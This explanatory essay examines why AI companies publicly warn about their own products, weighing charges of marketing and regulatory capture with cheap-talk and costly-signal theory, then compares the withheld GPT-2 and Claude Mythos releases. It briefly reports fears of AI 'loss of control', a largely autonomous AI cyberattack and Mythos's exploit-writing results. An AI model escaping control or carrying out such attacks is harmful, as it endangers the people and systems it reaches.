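# Strategic communication about AI risk: audiences, intent and effects

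## Who warns about AI danger, and what are they accused of?

For more than a decade, people who build, fund and study artificial intelligence (AI) have warned in public that it could do severe harm. The dangers they name range from cyberattacks to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many of them are warning about their own products, which is unusual in business, and much of the argument about AI concerns what they hope to gain from these warnings.

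### Who speaks, and who listens

The best-known people warning about AI danger run companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. They are Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Current and former employees of these companies also give warnings. In September 2026, a researcher named Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic after four months and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives", Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend), publicly agreed with him and kept his job. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at more than 10%.

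Warnings also come from outside the companies, from academics such as Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could criticise it freely, and from campaign groups such as the Future of Life Institute and Stop AI. Politicians repeat the warnings. Coxon's post on X drew 142 million views, and by the next afternoon Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, was describing a "blind race to build a death machine first". Ted Cruz, a Republican senator better known for wanting to beat China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening".

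A post like Coxon's reaches investors, lawmakers, customers and possible recruits as well as the general public, whoever he had in mind. According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), such talk can bring a company publicity for a product that sounds powerful, influence over regulation, recruits who want to do important work, and investment. (News outlets profit as well, since alarm draws readers.) These audiences cannot easily check what they hear. The laboratories work with new models weeks before anyone else sees them, so laboratory staff are often warning about progress that outsiders cannot observe.

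In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared misuse. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter eventually received more than 30,000 signatures. That May, Altman testified before the US Senate, and he and Amodei signed a brief statement on the risk of extinction. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from general release. More warnings followed between June and November 2026, while Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. By November Anthropic was also describing the dangers to investors in its S-1, the registration document that US law requires before such a sale.

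In June, the news agency AFP drew attention to the timing of the companies' warnings in a report that The Star published as *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*. Both companies had just announced preliminary filings for an initial public offering (IPO), a first sale of shares. Both were also talking about recursive self-improvement, a stage at which AI systems would design and train their successors with little human help. Anthropic thought this was plausible but uncertain and spoke of a possible "loss of control", while OpenAI predicted it by March 2028 and treated it as a goal. Each suggested an international arrangement to slow the whole industry. Anthropic's version would suspend frontier development only if no competitor used the pause to get ahead, a condition that hardly anyone expected the industry to meet soon. Meanwhile, each company was releasing a new model every four to six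 weeks.

### Three accusations

Critics quoted in that report, and many others since, accuse the speakers of advertising their product's power, inviting rules that shut out rivals, and distracting from harm that AI already does.

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings about AI danger serve as advertising. Companies with record valuations need to be selling a technology of record power, he argues, and nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation. Gary Marcus, an academic and a prominent critic of AI hype, told AFP that the laboratories' talk of a slowdown struck him as "pre-IPO marketing". In his account, however, the companies are trying to calm a public that has turned against AI, so they are selling their own sense of responsibility more than the strength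 of the product.

Serazio argues from incentives but does not measure how much companies earned from the warnings. His own research complicates the argument a little. He found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment in more than seventy television commercials for AI. If fear sold subscriptions, we would expect some of it in the companies' advertising, so his theory seems to fit investors better than customers.

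The second accusation is regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay in which he called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (Quartz, *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*). The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's chief adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was still making the accusation in August 2026, when Fortune (2026) explained the reasoning behind it, which is that Anthropic frightens the government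 into strict rules that only Anthropic can easily comply with, and its competition disappears.

Yann LeCun, a French AI researcher who long worked at Meta, makes a similar charge in defense of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. In a post quoted by Futurism, he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to capture the industry. Later, Anthropic described a cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and Senator Murphy called for tougher regulation. According to The Decoder, LeCun then accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to stoke fear in order to shut out open competitors.

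Sacks and LeCun are right that companies with closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones, but there is also a real safety argument for that scrutiny. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) presents both. Amodei argues that a developer who has released a model's weights can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. Supporters of open models agree, but they see this as the main attraction, because no single company then controls who uses the technology. A rule requiring developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would follow from Amodei's argument and would also rule out his open competitors, so nobody could tell from the rule alone whether its author wanted to improve safety or exclude competitors.

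Amodei replied to Sacks in October 2025 with a long statement disputing "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's policy positions. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist whose firm has invested in Anthropic (Fortune, 2025), called the company "one of the good guys". The accusers have interests at stake too. Sacks comes from venture capital, which makes its money from start-ups, and LeCun's employer had released its own open-weight models.

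The third accusation, distraction, comes mostly from researchers and campaigners who study the harm AI does now. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, told AFP that the real danger lies in the present, in job losses, surveillance and the concentration of power. The linguist Emily Bender goes further and denies that there is a serious future danger. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) argue that "doomers" and "boosters" are alike because both believe that AI is inevitable and will be autonomous and powerful. They think policymakers who repeat the warnings have fallen for Big Tech's own story. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, published in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Bender (2026) argue that talk of "rogue models" shifts responsibility from a company to its product,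 and that the hacking incidents behind such talk resulted from poor security.

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, a journalist at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, uses recent history to argue for the distraction story in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026). He writes that tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, whereas AI companies answer it by pointing to a larger future harm. He observes that Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in March 2023 and that none of them paused. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the May statement and praised voluntary rules moments later. Within months she was pressing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. The sequence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the warnings caused the retreat from regulation.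 Kayser-Bril himself thinks it more likely that executives noticed a useful story than that they planned one.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), by the philosophers Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, examines the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harm. Such talk is said to do this in four ways: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, turns companies' public statements towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not yet exist. Swoboda and colleagues found these claims largely unsupported. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. Attention to one danger may even increase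 attention to others, though they accept that some trade-offs are likely. Their evidence consists of examples, mostly American and all from before 2025, and one co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. The examples still count against the strong version of the claim, that concern about extinction crowds out everything else.

### Criti-hype

Many of the critics use the word "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, who teaches science and technology studies at Virginia Tech, coined it in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". He was complaining about critics who take a company's boasts at face value, worry about what such a powerful product will do, and so spread the boasts further.

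Scholars still use the word in that sense. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI in the United States, gives the example of software said to read people's emotions. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act dealt with mass emotional manipulation, which assumes the software works. Campaigners had to redirect the drafters' attention to the harm these products were actually causing.

By 2026, writers had come to apply the term "criti-hype" to technology companies themselves. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an article for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, uses it to mean the "hyperbolic self-criticism" with which these companies promote their own power. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour applies it to Anthropic's staff in the same way. An earlier podcast that Vice made with Vinsel came close to this meaning when it described people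 who predict ruin while "selling something".

The two senses of criti-hype need different evidence. In Vinsel's original sense, the critic is accused of a factual mistake, so the charge fails if the technology turns out to be as powerful as the company said. In the newer sense, a company can be accused of advertising its product's danger even if the danger is real.

### Four questions in one dispute

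Coxon anticipated the charge, writing that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that "this is not a marketing stunt". The basic reply to all three accusations is that the speakers mean what they say, and a fair amount of evidence supports it. Swoboda and colleagues point out that many signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction had no company to promote. Seymour traces the fears back to the founding of OpenAI in 2015, years before it had anything to sell, although it did have donors and recruits to win.

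Oddly, many of the accusers accept that the people giving the warnings may be sincere. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. In his account, they keep building AI because they think someone worse would do it otherwise, so the risk itself becomes the justification for the work. Bender and her co-authors write of a subculture that "fervently believes" in its machine god. Serazio thinks the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". If these critics are right, proof of sincerity would do little to settle the dispute.

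People in this dispute regularly conflate four questions: whether the warning is true, whether the speaker believes it, whether the speaker profits from it, and whether it changes policy. A warning can be profitable and still be true. Seymour considers the warnings false, sincere and profitable. Jones finds the predictions childish but considers AI-built bioweapons and attacks on critical infrastructure a serious risk. Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, sets aside whether the warnings are true. He argues that hype matters because it concentrates power and resources in the AI industry, and that it would do so even if every claim were accurate.

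Each question also needs different evidence. Whether AI could escape human control depends on what the systems can do and how they behave, not on anyone's motives. The evidence for a speaker's sincerity is their conduct, including what they give up by speaking. Showing that warnings bring in money would require knowing how much would have arrived without them, which is difficult because investors were already rushing to fund the industry.

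The accusers disagree about how warnings affect policy. Sacks says that warnings lead to heavy regulation, and that Anthropic wants this because smaller rivals cannot afford it. Kayser-Bril says that they lead to light regulation, because politicians worried about the end of the world leave discrimination and deepfakes to voluntary codes. Both could be right if lawmakers were strict about frontier models and lax about everything else, or if Washington and Brussels reacted differently. But a new rule, or the lack of one, is not by itself proof that the warnings worked as planned.

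## How can one warning serve investors and policymakers at once?

When a company calls its own model dangerous, investors, customers and lawmakers all hear the same warning, and each group can draw its own conclusion. Investors tend to infer that the model is capable. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, explains the reasoning in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*: a technology that can destroy the world "has to be worth a lot".

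Customers may infer from a warning that they need protection. Anthropic said that Mythos, its withheld model, had found thousands of serious security flaws in software. Sam Altman compared this to announcing a bomb and then selling shelters for $100 million, "but only if we pick you as a customer", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He also granted that some of the safety concerns were real.

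Lawmakers may infer that they need rules, and experts to help run them. At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman proposed federal safety standards and independent audits. Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* reported that Senator John Kennedy then asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer them. The question came close to offering Altman a regulator's post with authority over his own company, and he answered that he loved his current job.

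A dangerous model is not always a valuable one. Some dangers do require ability, and a model that finds thousands of flaws is useful both to attackers and to the people who fix them. But a model can also be dangerous because it is unreliable or because its maker guards it badly, and neither failing makes it more valuable. Gebru and Bender attribute the recent hacking incidents to these failings. A very capable model may also earn little if it is too dangerous to sell.

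The same inference came up in arguments about social media. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw recounts the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint that Mark Zuckerberg was selling investors a "mind-control ray", an exaggerated power to make people buy things. Belief in that power would make citizens want to ban it and investors want to own it.

### Cheap talk

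Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it at the time. Many warnings about AI fit that description because, as Axios notes, the laboratories have early training data on future models months in advance.

Cheap talk can carry information. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a sender who knows something and a receiver whose action affects them both. If the two want the same thing, the sender can tell the truth and the receiver can believe it. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the receiver learns nothing useful, a result that game theorists call babbling (MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* covers both cases). When their interests only partly align, the sender can give a credible rough report, but not a credible precise one.

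Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to be at any level from 0 to 100, and lawmakers want their rules to be as strict as the model is dangerous. The company wants rules 10 points stricter than that, perhaps because stricter rules would burden its rivals more than itself. If lawmakers took the danger figures it reported literally, the company would add 10 to each, so lawmakers can't rely on exact figures.

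If the company can say only "low" or "high", and "low" means anything below 30, lawmakers set the rules at 15, the middle of that range, when they hear "low" and at 65 when they hear "high". A company whose model stands at exactly 30 wants rules at 40, which is 25 points from both, so it doesn't care which word it uses. It prefers "low" if its model is safer than that and "high" if its model is more dangerous. The company therefore has no reason to lie when its report is this rough, even though it is biased.

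If the company wanted rules 25 points too strict, even this would fail and lawmakers would learn nothing. Crawford and Sobel found that talk is generally more informative when the two sides' interests are more alike. The same arithmetic applies to a company that wants lax rules and plays down the danger.

### Adding a second audience

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, studied what happens when two audiences with different interests hear the same statement. One of their examples is a firm that wants a high credit rating from bond-raters and low wage demands from its union. In private, it would tell the bond-raters that business is good and the union that business is bad, so neither should believe it. If it has to make one public statement to both, a lie that helps it with one audience hurts it with the other. The public statement can therefore be believable even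 though the firm could not have convinced either audience in private, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline.

An AI company can be in the same position. Suppose it has either a powerful, dangerous model or a weak, harmless one, and only the company knows which. If people believe the model is dangerous, investors put in more money and regulators impose rules. A company with a powerful model gains 10 from the investors, but one with a weak model gains only 3 because it will have less to show them later. The rules cost either company 4. If people believe the model is harmless, neither happens and the company gets 0.

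In private, both kinds of company would tell investors "dangerous", since gaining 10 or 3 is better than gaining nothing, and both would tell regulators "harmless" to avoid losing 4. Neither audience would learn anything, because it would hear the same message from either kind of company.

| If both audiences believe a public warning | Powerful model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from investors | +10 | +3 |
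| Effect of regulation | −4 | −4 |
| Total | +6 | −1 |
| Total if regulation is worth +2 instead | +12 | +5 |

If the warning is public, a company with a powerful model has a net gain of 6 from giving it. A company with a weak model would lose 1, so it keeps quiet. Investors and regulators can both believe the warning because only a company with a powerful, dangerous model would give it.

Now suppose that regulation is worth 2 to either company, because it shuts out rivals. Both companies gain by warning, so each gives the same warning whether or not its model is dangerous. The warning therefore gives listeners no more reason than before to believe in the danger or to doubt it.

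So whether a warning is credible depends on whether regulation would hurt the speaker. With these numbers, regulation has to cost more than 3 to keep the weak company from bluffing, but less than 10 so that the powerful one will still give the warning.

The prospect of regulation deters bluffing only if its expected cost to the bluffing company exceeds what that company would gain from investors. Many proposed rules apply only to the most powerful models. If such a rule cost the powerful company 4 and the weak one nothing, the weak one could warn freely and collect its 3 from investors. Bluffing also pays if lawmakers are unlikely to act. Even if regulation cost both companies 4, a warning that raised its chance by only 50 percentage points would have an expected cost of 2, less than the 3 gained from investors.

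A company can further limit what it stands to lose from a warning by attaching conditions to it. Anthropic's call for a slowdown in June 2026 applied only if its peers agreed and somebody could enforce the deal, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Anthropic would lose nothing if these conditions weren't met, and its rivals would also have to slow down if they were. A company that sincerely thought a lone pause would be useless might propose the same thing, so outsiders can infer little from the proposal about whether Anthropic was sincere.

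The same test applies to people who reassure the public. In July 2026, amid talk of banning open-weight models, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter urging Washington not to restrict them, and more than 100 companies signed it, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on, so light regulation suits both its investors and its customers. The letter may be right, but Nvidia's willingness to publish it is poor evidence of that, because none of the audiences the company depends on would obviously punish it for playing down a danger.

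### Discipline and subversion

Farrell and Gibbons state the general condition for honesty. A speaker can be believed in public if the total gain from telling the truth instead of lying, added across both audiences, is not negative in any state of the world. A speaker with good reason to be honest with each audience in private will therefore also be honest in public. The reverse does not hold, as the example of the AI company showed.

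Sometimes only one audience needs the other's presence to believe a warning. Suppose investors check a company's products so closely that a weak company loses 5 by overselling its model, while a powerful one gains 10 from being believed. Investors can then trust what they hear in private. Regulators can't trust what they hear in private, since both companies would like to avoid the cost of 4. In public, the powerful company gains 6 by giving the warning and the weak one would lose 9, so regulators can believe it because investors are listening too. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline.

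But if the rules cost 12 instead of 4, the powerful company would lose 2 by warning in public, so it keeps quiet, and investors lose the information it would have given them in private. This is subversion, in which one audience's presence prevents honest communication with another. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a recommendation letter, whose writer may be less honest if the subject will read it.

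Subversion is a reason not to distrust a warning just because it is private. According to the Internet Governance Project, executives of Anthropic and OpenAI privately warned Washington in the summer of 2026 that Chinese firms were "distilling" American models, meaning training their own systems on the outputs of better ones. An official could reasonably think that the executives were speaking more frankly than they would in public. But both companies stood to gain if Washington restricted their Chinese competitors, and there was no second audience to deter a false claim. Farrell and Gibbons left open what a listener should infer when someone says in private what they could have said in public.

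### Do people behave this way?

Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested the theory on 48 Princeton students, who played for money. In each round, only one student saw whether the state was heads or tails. That student sent a message about it, and the others chose an action. The students played first in pairs and then in groups of three, in which both receivers got the same message. Battaglini and Makarov built each three-person game by adding together two of the two-person games, to see what the second receiver changed.

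In the mutual discipline game, the sender always wanted one receiver to choose action A and the other action B. Senders who addressed each receiver separately told the truth only 43% and 63% of the time, not far from the 50% expected if messages carried no information. When they had to address both at once, they told the truth 94% of the time.

The listeners did less well. In the two private games they acted on the message 81% and 85% of the time, although it was little more reliable than a coin toss. They made the opposite mistake in the one-sided discipline game, where senders were truthful 92% of the time but the listener whose interests conflicted with the sender's believed them only 17% of the time. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that this listener noticed the conflict but overlooked the other listener, whose presence was keeping the sender honest. Such mistakes became less common with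 practice.

If lawmakers think as these students did, some will believe warnings that they should ignore. Others will dismiss a credible warning because they see that the company wants something from them and forget that investors are listening too. But the students had a large advantage, because the experimenters showed them everyone's payoffs. Nobody outside an AI company knows exactly what a new rule would be worth to it, and lawmakers need that number to work out whether to believe the company's warning.

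European data give a rough idea of how organisations behave outside the laboratory. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, compared the written submissions of 348 respondents to an EU consultation on AI with the same respondents' answers to its survey. Business associations expressed more concern about AI risk in their submissions than in the survey. Public authorities showed a smaller gap, or one in the opposite direction.

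One explanation Batzdorfer and Santagiustina offer is that regulators, competitors, customers and investors all read such submissions, and a business can present itself as a leader on safety by stressing the risks. They name Anthropic as a recent example. They rightly do not treat the gap between the submissions and the survey as proof of strategic intent. A language model scored the submissions for how prominent the concern was, whereas the survey measured how strong it was, and the two measures of concern about safety were almost uncorrelated. The consultation also ran in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT.

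### What the model leaves out

Real warnings also reach voters, whose opposition is increasingly expensive for AI companies. Local opposition and other obstacles blocked or delayed 48 data centre projects worth over $150 billion in 2025, according to CNBC figures in Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). Public hostility could make a warning credible again even where regulation helps the speaker. In the example with regulation worth 2, a backlash that reduced each company's payoff by 6 would leave the powerful one with a gain of 6 and the weak one with a loss of 1. But an angry town council blocks data centres regardless of which company gave the warning, so much of the harm falls on the speaker's competitors.

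In the original model, the speaker is one of two types, and if honest talk is possible with each audience in private, it is also possible in public. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) allows three types and finds cases in which honest talk is possible with each audience in private but nothing said in public is credible.

The model also covers only a single statement, and Farrell and Gibbons deliberately leave out reputation. A company that warns every few months has a record to protect, which ought to make it more careful. But reputation works best when listeners find out who was right. If a company says that an AI model might cause a catastrophe and none follows, the claim may have been false, or it may have been true and the catastrophe was avoided by luck or because people heeded the warning.

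According to *Lobbying with two audiences*, mutual discipline disappears if the speaker can prove what it says. In the AI example, the company with the powerful model could show investors a test result in private, and they would assume that a company with no result to show had a weak model. Investors would therefore believe the company even if regulators were not listening.

Most warnings fall between a claim that nobody can check and one that the speaker can prove. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats those cases as two ends of a range. In the middle, the speaker can lie, but at some cost. A warning in a securities filing belongs in the middle because investors can sue over a false one.

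The model's most serious omission is the speaker's uncertainty. In the model, the company knows for certain whether its product is dangerous, but real developers argue about this among themselves. A warning can then reveal only what the speaker believes, which may be wrong. Incentives can also shape that belief. Ng writes in The Batch that he has seen people get attention and praise for mild statements about danger and become more alarmist over time, partly to stay consistent with what they had already said. People who have talked themselves into a view aren't lying, so the threat of being caught in a lie doesn't restrain them. The same could happen to optimists whose colleagues reward optimism.

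### Costly signals

When talk alone is not credible, a speaker can send what economists call a costly signal, an act that would be too difficult or expensive for someone whose claim was false. The economist Michael Spence set out the theory in 1973, using education as his example. If able students find a degree easier to complete than others do, employers can take the degree as a sign of ability, even if the student learned nothing useful, because a less able person would have found it too much trouble.

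A costly signal could make the warning credible in the case where regulation is worth 2. The powerful company gains 12 from being believed and the weak one gains 5. If backing the warning meant giving up 8, for example by keeping a finished model off the market for some months, the powerful company would still come out 4 ahead but the weak one would lose 3, so only the powerful company would do it. Any sacrifice between 5 and 12 would work. A delay that sacrificed only 2, perhaps because the model wasn't ready anyway, would not, since both companies would still gain.

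The cost must come from the act itself, not from how people react to it. Farrell and Gibbons illustrate this with accounting methods. During the inflation of the 1970s, many American firms kept using a method that reported higher profits, perhaps to impress the stock market, although it also raised their taxes. Their statements were not cheap talk, because the tax bill depended directly on the reported profit, whatever the tax authorities believed.

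But a costly act may not prove what people think it proves. In the example, it shows that the company has a powerful model, because only such a company expects to earn the money back, but it does not show that the executives are afraid of the model. To separate frightened executives from calculating ones, an act would have to cost more than someone who did not believe in the danger would pay, even for the publicity.

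### Baptists and bootleggers

In the theory so far, the company is the only speaker, but a rule usually has several supporters with different reasons. Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), described a coalition that he thought explained many regulations. When he reviewed proposed rules for the US government in the 1970s, he expected companies to oppose the expensive ones, but some companies were afraid that he would succeed in getting rid of the rules.

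Yandle's example is the law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support it because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support it because it removes their legal competition for a day. Regulators are also content, because the law is easy to administer. Yandle thought that such coalitions do best when there is a real public concern. In a later article, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, he called his theory "perhaps novel but crude".

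Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, applied the theory to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. The Baptists are people who truly believe that AI threatens humanity. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source competitors. He argues that the bootleggers usually win, citing the banking reforms after the 2008 crisis, which in his account left the biggest banks larger than before.

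Andreessen also argues that people who build AI while warning about it are indirectly boasting about their work. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann on Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin."

Andreessen's definition of a bootlegger widens during the essay to include anyone who receives a salary or a grant to "foster AI panic", and he names universities and think tanks among the funders. Yandle's bootleggers profited from the law itself, whereas a university researcher may draw the same salary whether or not a rule passes. In published critical notes on the essay, Alan Jacobs observed that one of its links led to researchers who already worked at Stanford and had reported both benefits and dangers of AI. Andreessen would also qualify under so loose a standard, though on the other side of the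 debate. TIME reported that his fund backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023. Those companies stood to gain if the rules stayed light.

Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* has since made the same charge against Amodei, who wrote in June 2026 that the most powerful AI systems might come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" and called for much more regulation. Altman, who asked the Senate for federal standards in 2023, has made a similar charge against his rival. According to Neowin, he said fear-based marketing was probably the most effective way to justify the position that "we need control of AI, just us".

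If the charge is correct and some supporters of a rule want it for the money, the cheap-talk model gives a reason to discount what those supporters say about the danger. It gives no reason to discount supporters who gain nothing, and it doesn't settle whether the rule is good. Andreessen accepts this, writing that "it isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives". Ng says he usually argues about a policy's effects because motives are hard to guess.

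The same fact can make a rule more attractive and a company's warning harder to trust. Sacks has mocked Amodei for wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. If Kahn is right, the rules would do AI companies little harm, which is a reason to adopt them. But a company that expects to thrive under the rules gives up little by asking for them, so its request is weaker evidence that the danger is real.

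The motives still help show where a rule might go wrong. A bootlegger makes money on Sundays only because people keep drinking, so his profits are a sign that the law isn't stopping them. An AI company could likewise profit from a licensing rule that kept small developers out but left its own models, perhaps the most dangerous ones, largely unaffected.

The details of a rule matter for the same reason. Yandle describes a regulation that required petrochemical plants to cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack. A target for the whole plant would have reduced pollution just as much for far less money. Someone could support clean air and still object to that regulation. Similarly, someone worried about AI can ask whether a cheaper rule would give the same protection while shutting out fewer competitors.

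## What happened when companies called a model too dangerous to release?

Withholding a finished model could make a company's warning credible, if doing so costs the company enough. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos in 2026. There is now enough evidence to compare what each company said with what happened afterward.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model, trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, could write several coherent paragraphs on a subject of the user's choice. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned other researchers and the public that people could use such a model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. The company therefore withheld the full version and published a much smaller one, calling this "an experiment in responsible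 disclosure". People now remember the decision by the phrase "too dangerous to release", which is stronger than OpenAI's description.

AI researchers debated OpenAI's decision to withhold its full model for months. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that developers should think about misuse before they publish. Opponents complained that outsiders couldn't check the results or build on them.

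In May, OpenAI switched to what it called a staged release, MIT Technology Review reported. It would publish progressively larger versions and look for misuse between releases. The February version had 124 million parameters (the values that training adjusts), about 8% of the full model's 1.5 billion. OpenAI released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

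Meanwhile, selected research institutions studied the full model. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a summary of OpenAI's 2019 report on the release, says that GPT-2's output could be as credible as New York Times articles and was very difficult to detect. The summary also reports that OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions it had released so far. In November, OpenAI said it still had no strong evidence of any.

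If GPT-2's writing is hard to detect, a careful propagandist could have used it and left few traces. But a flood of machine-written spam would have been hard to miss, and none came. Spammers and propagandists did use text generators later, when the models were much better, so OpenAI seems to have misjudged the timing of the harm more than its nature.

The precaution also did not stop others from replicating the model. Before OpenAI released the full version, it knew of five other groups that had done so, although some of them also chose a staged release.

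### Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that AI models can now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". One flaw the model found had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

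The larger claim was about exploiting flaws, which is a different skill from finding them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic using known flaws in Firefox. The company's previous best model had turned these flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos produced 181 working attacks. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so these attacks would not all have worked on a real user's computer.

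Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to find and fix flaws in their own software before other developers had equally capable models. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free usage, after which they would pay. It said it would sell models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous requests.

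Anthropic also withheld most of its evidence, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues instead published cryptographic hashes of some of their reports. A hash is a short string computed from a document. Nobody can recover the text from it or find a different text that produces the same string. When Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can compute its hash and confirm that the company had that document in April. Carlini and colleagues promised to publish each report within 135 days of telling the affected developer, and they admitted that until then the hashes prove nothing about what the reports contain.

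The same day, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street's leaders to the Treasury to make sure they were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). That account relies on anonymous sources, but White House adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television, as Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported. The summons was less dramatic than it sounds, because many of the bankers were already in Washington for another event. The American officials may have had more information than the public announcement gave, since Anthropic had been discussing the model with the US government. In May, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare for a "vulnerability patch wave",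 according to Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*.

Shares in security companies fell twice. On 27 March, after a data leak revealed that Anthropic was testing the model, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks each lost 5%, and Okta and Zscaler each lost 6%, according to Kumaresan (2026), in *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble*. On 9 April, two days after the announcement, Zscaler lost 11.4% and CrowdStrike lost 7.5%, according to CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*. CrowdStrike fell even though it was one of Anthropic's launch partners. Reuters' *US software stocks fall as Anthropic’s new AI model revives disruption fears* (2026) linked that day's fall in software shares to the withheld model.

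These price changes aren't adjusted for movements in the wider market, and CRN reports that analysts already disagreed about Zscaler's prospects. The losses didn't last. By 21 May, a fund that holds security companies had risen 26% that month, its best month since it began in 2019, according to Webull (2026). Perhaps investors had decided that more capable attackers would bring security companies more customers.

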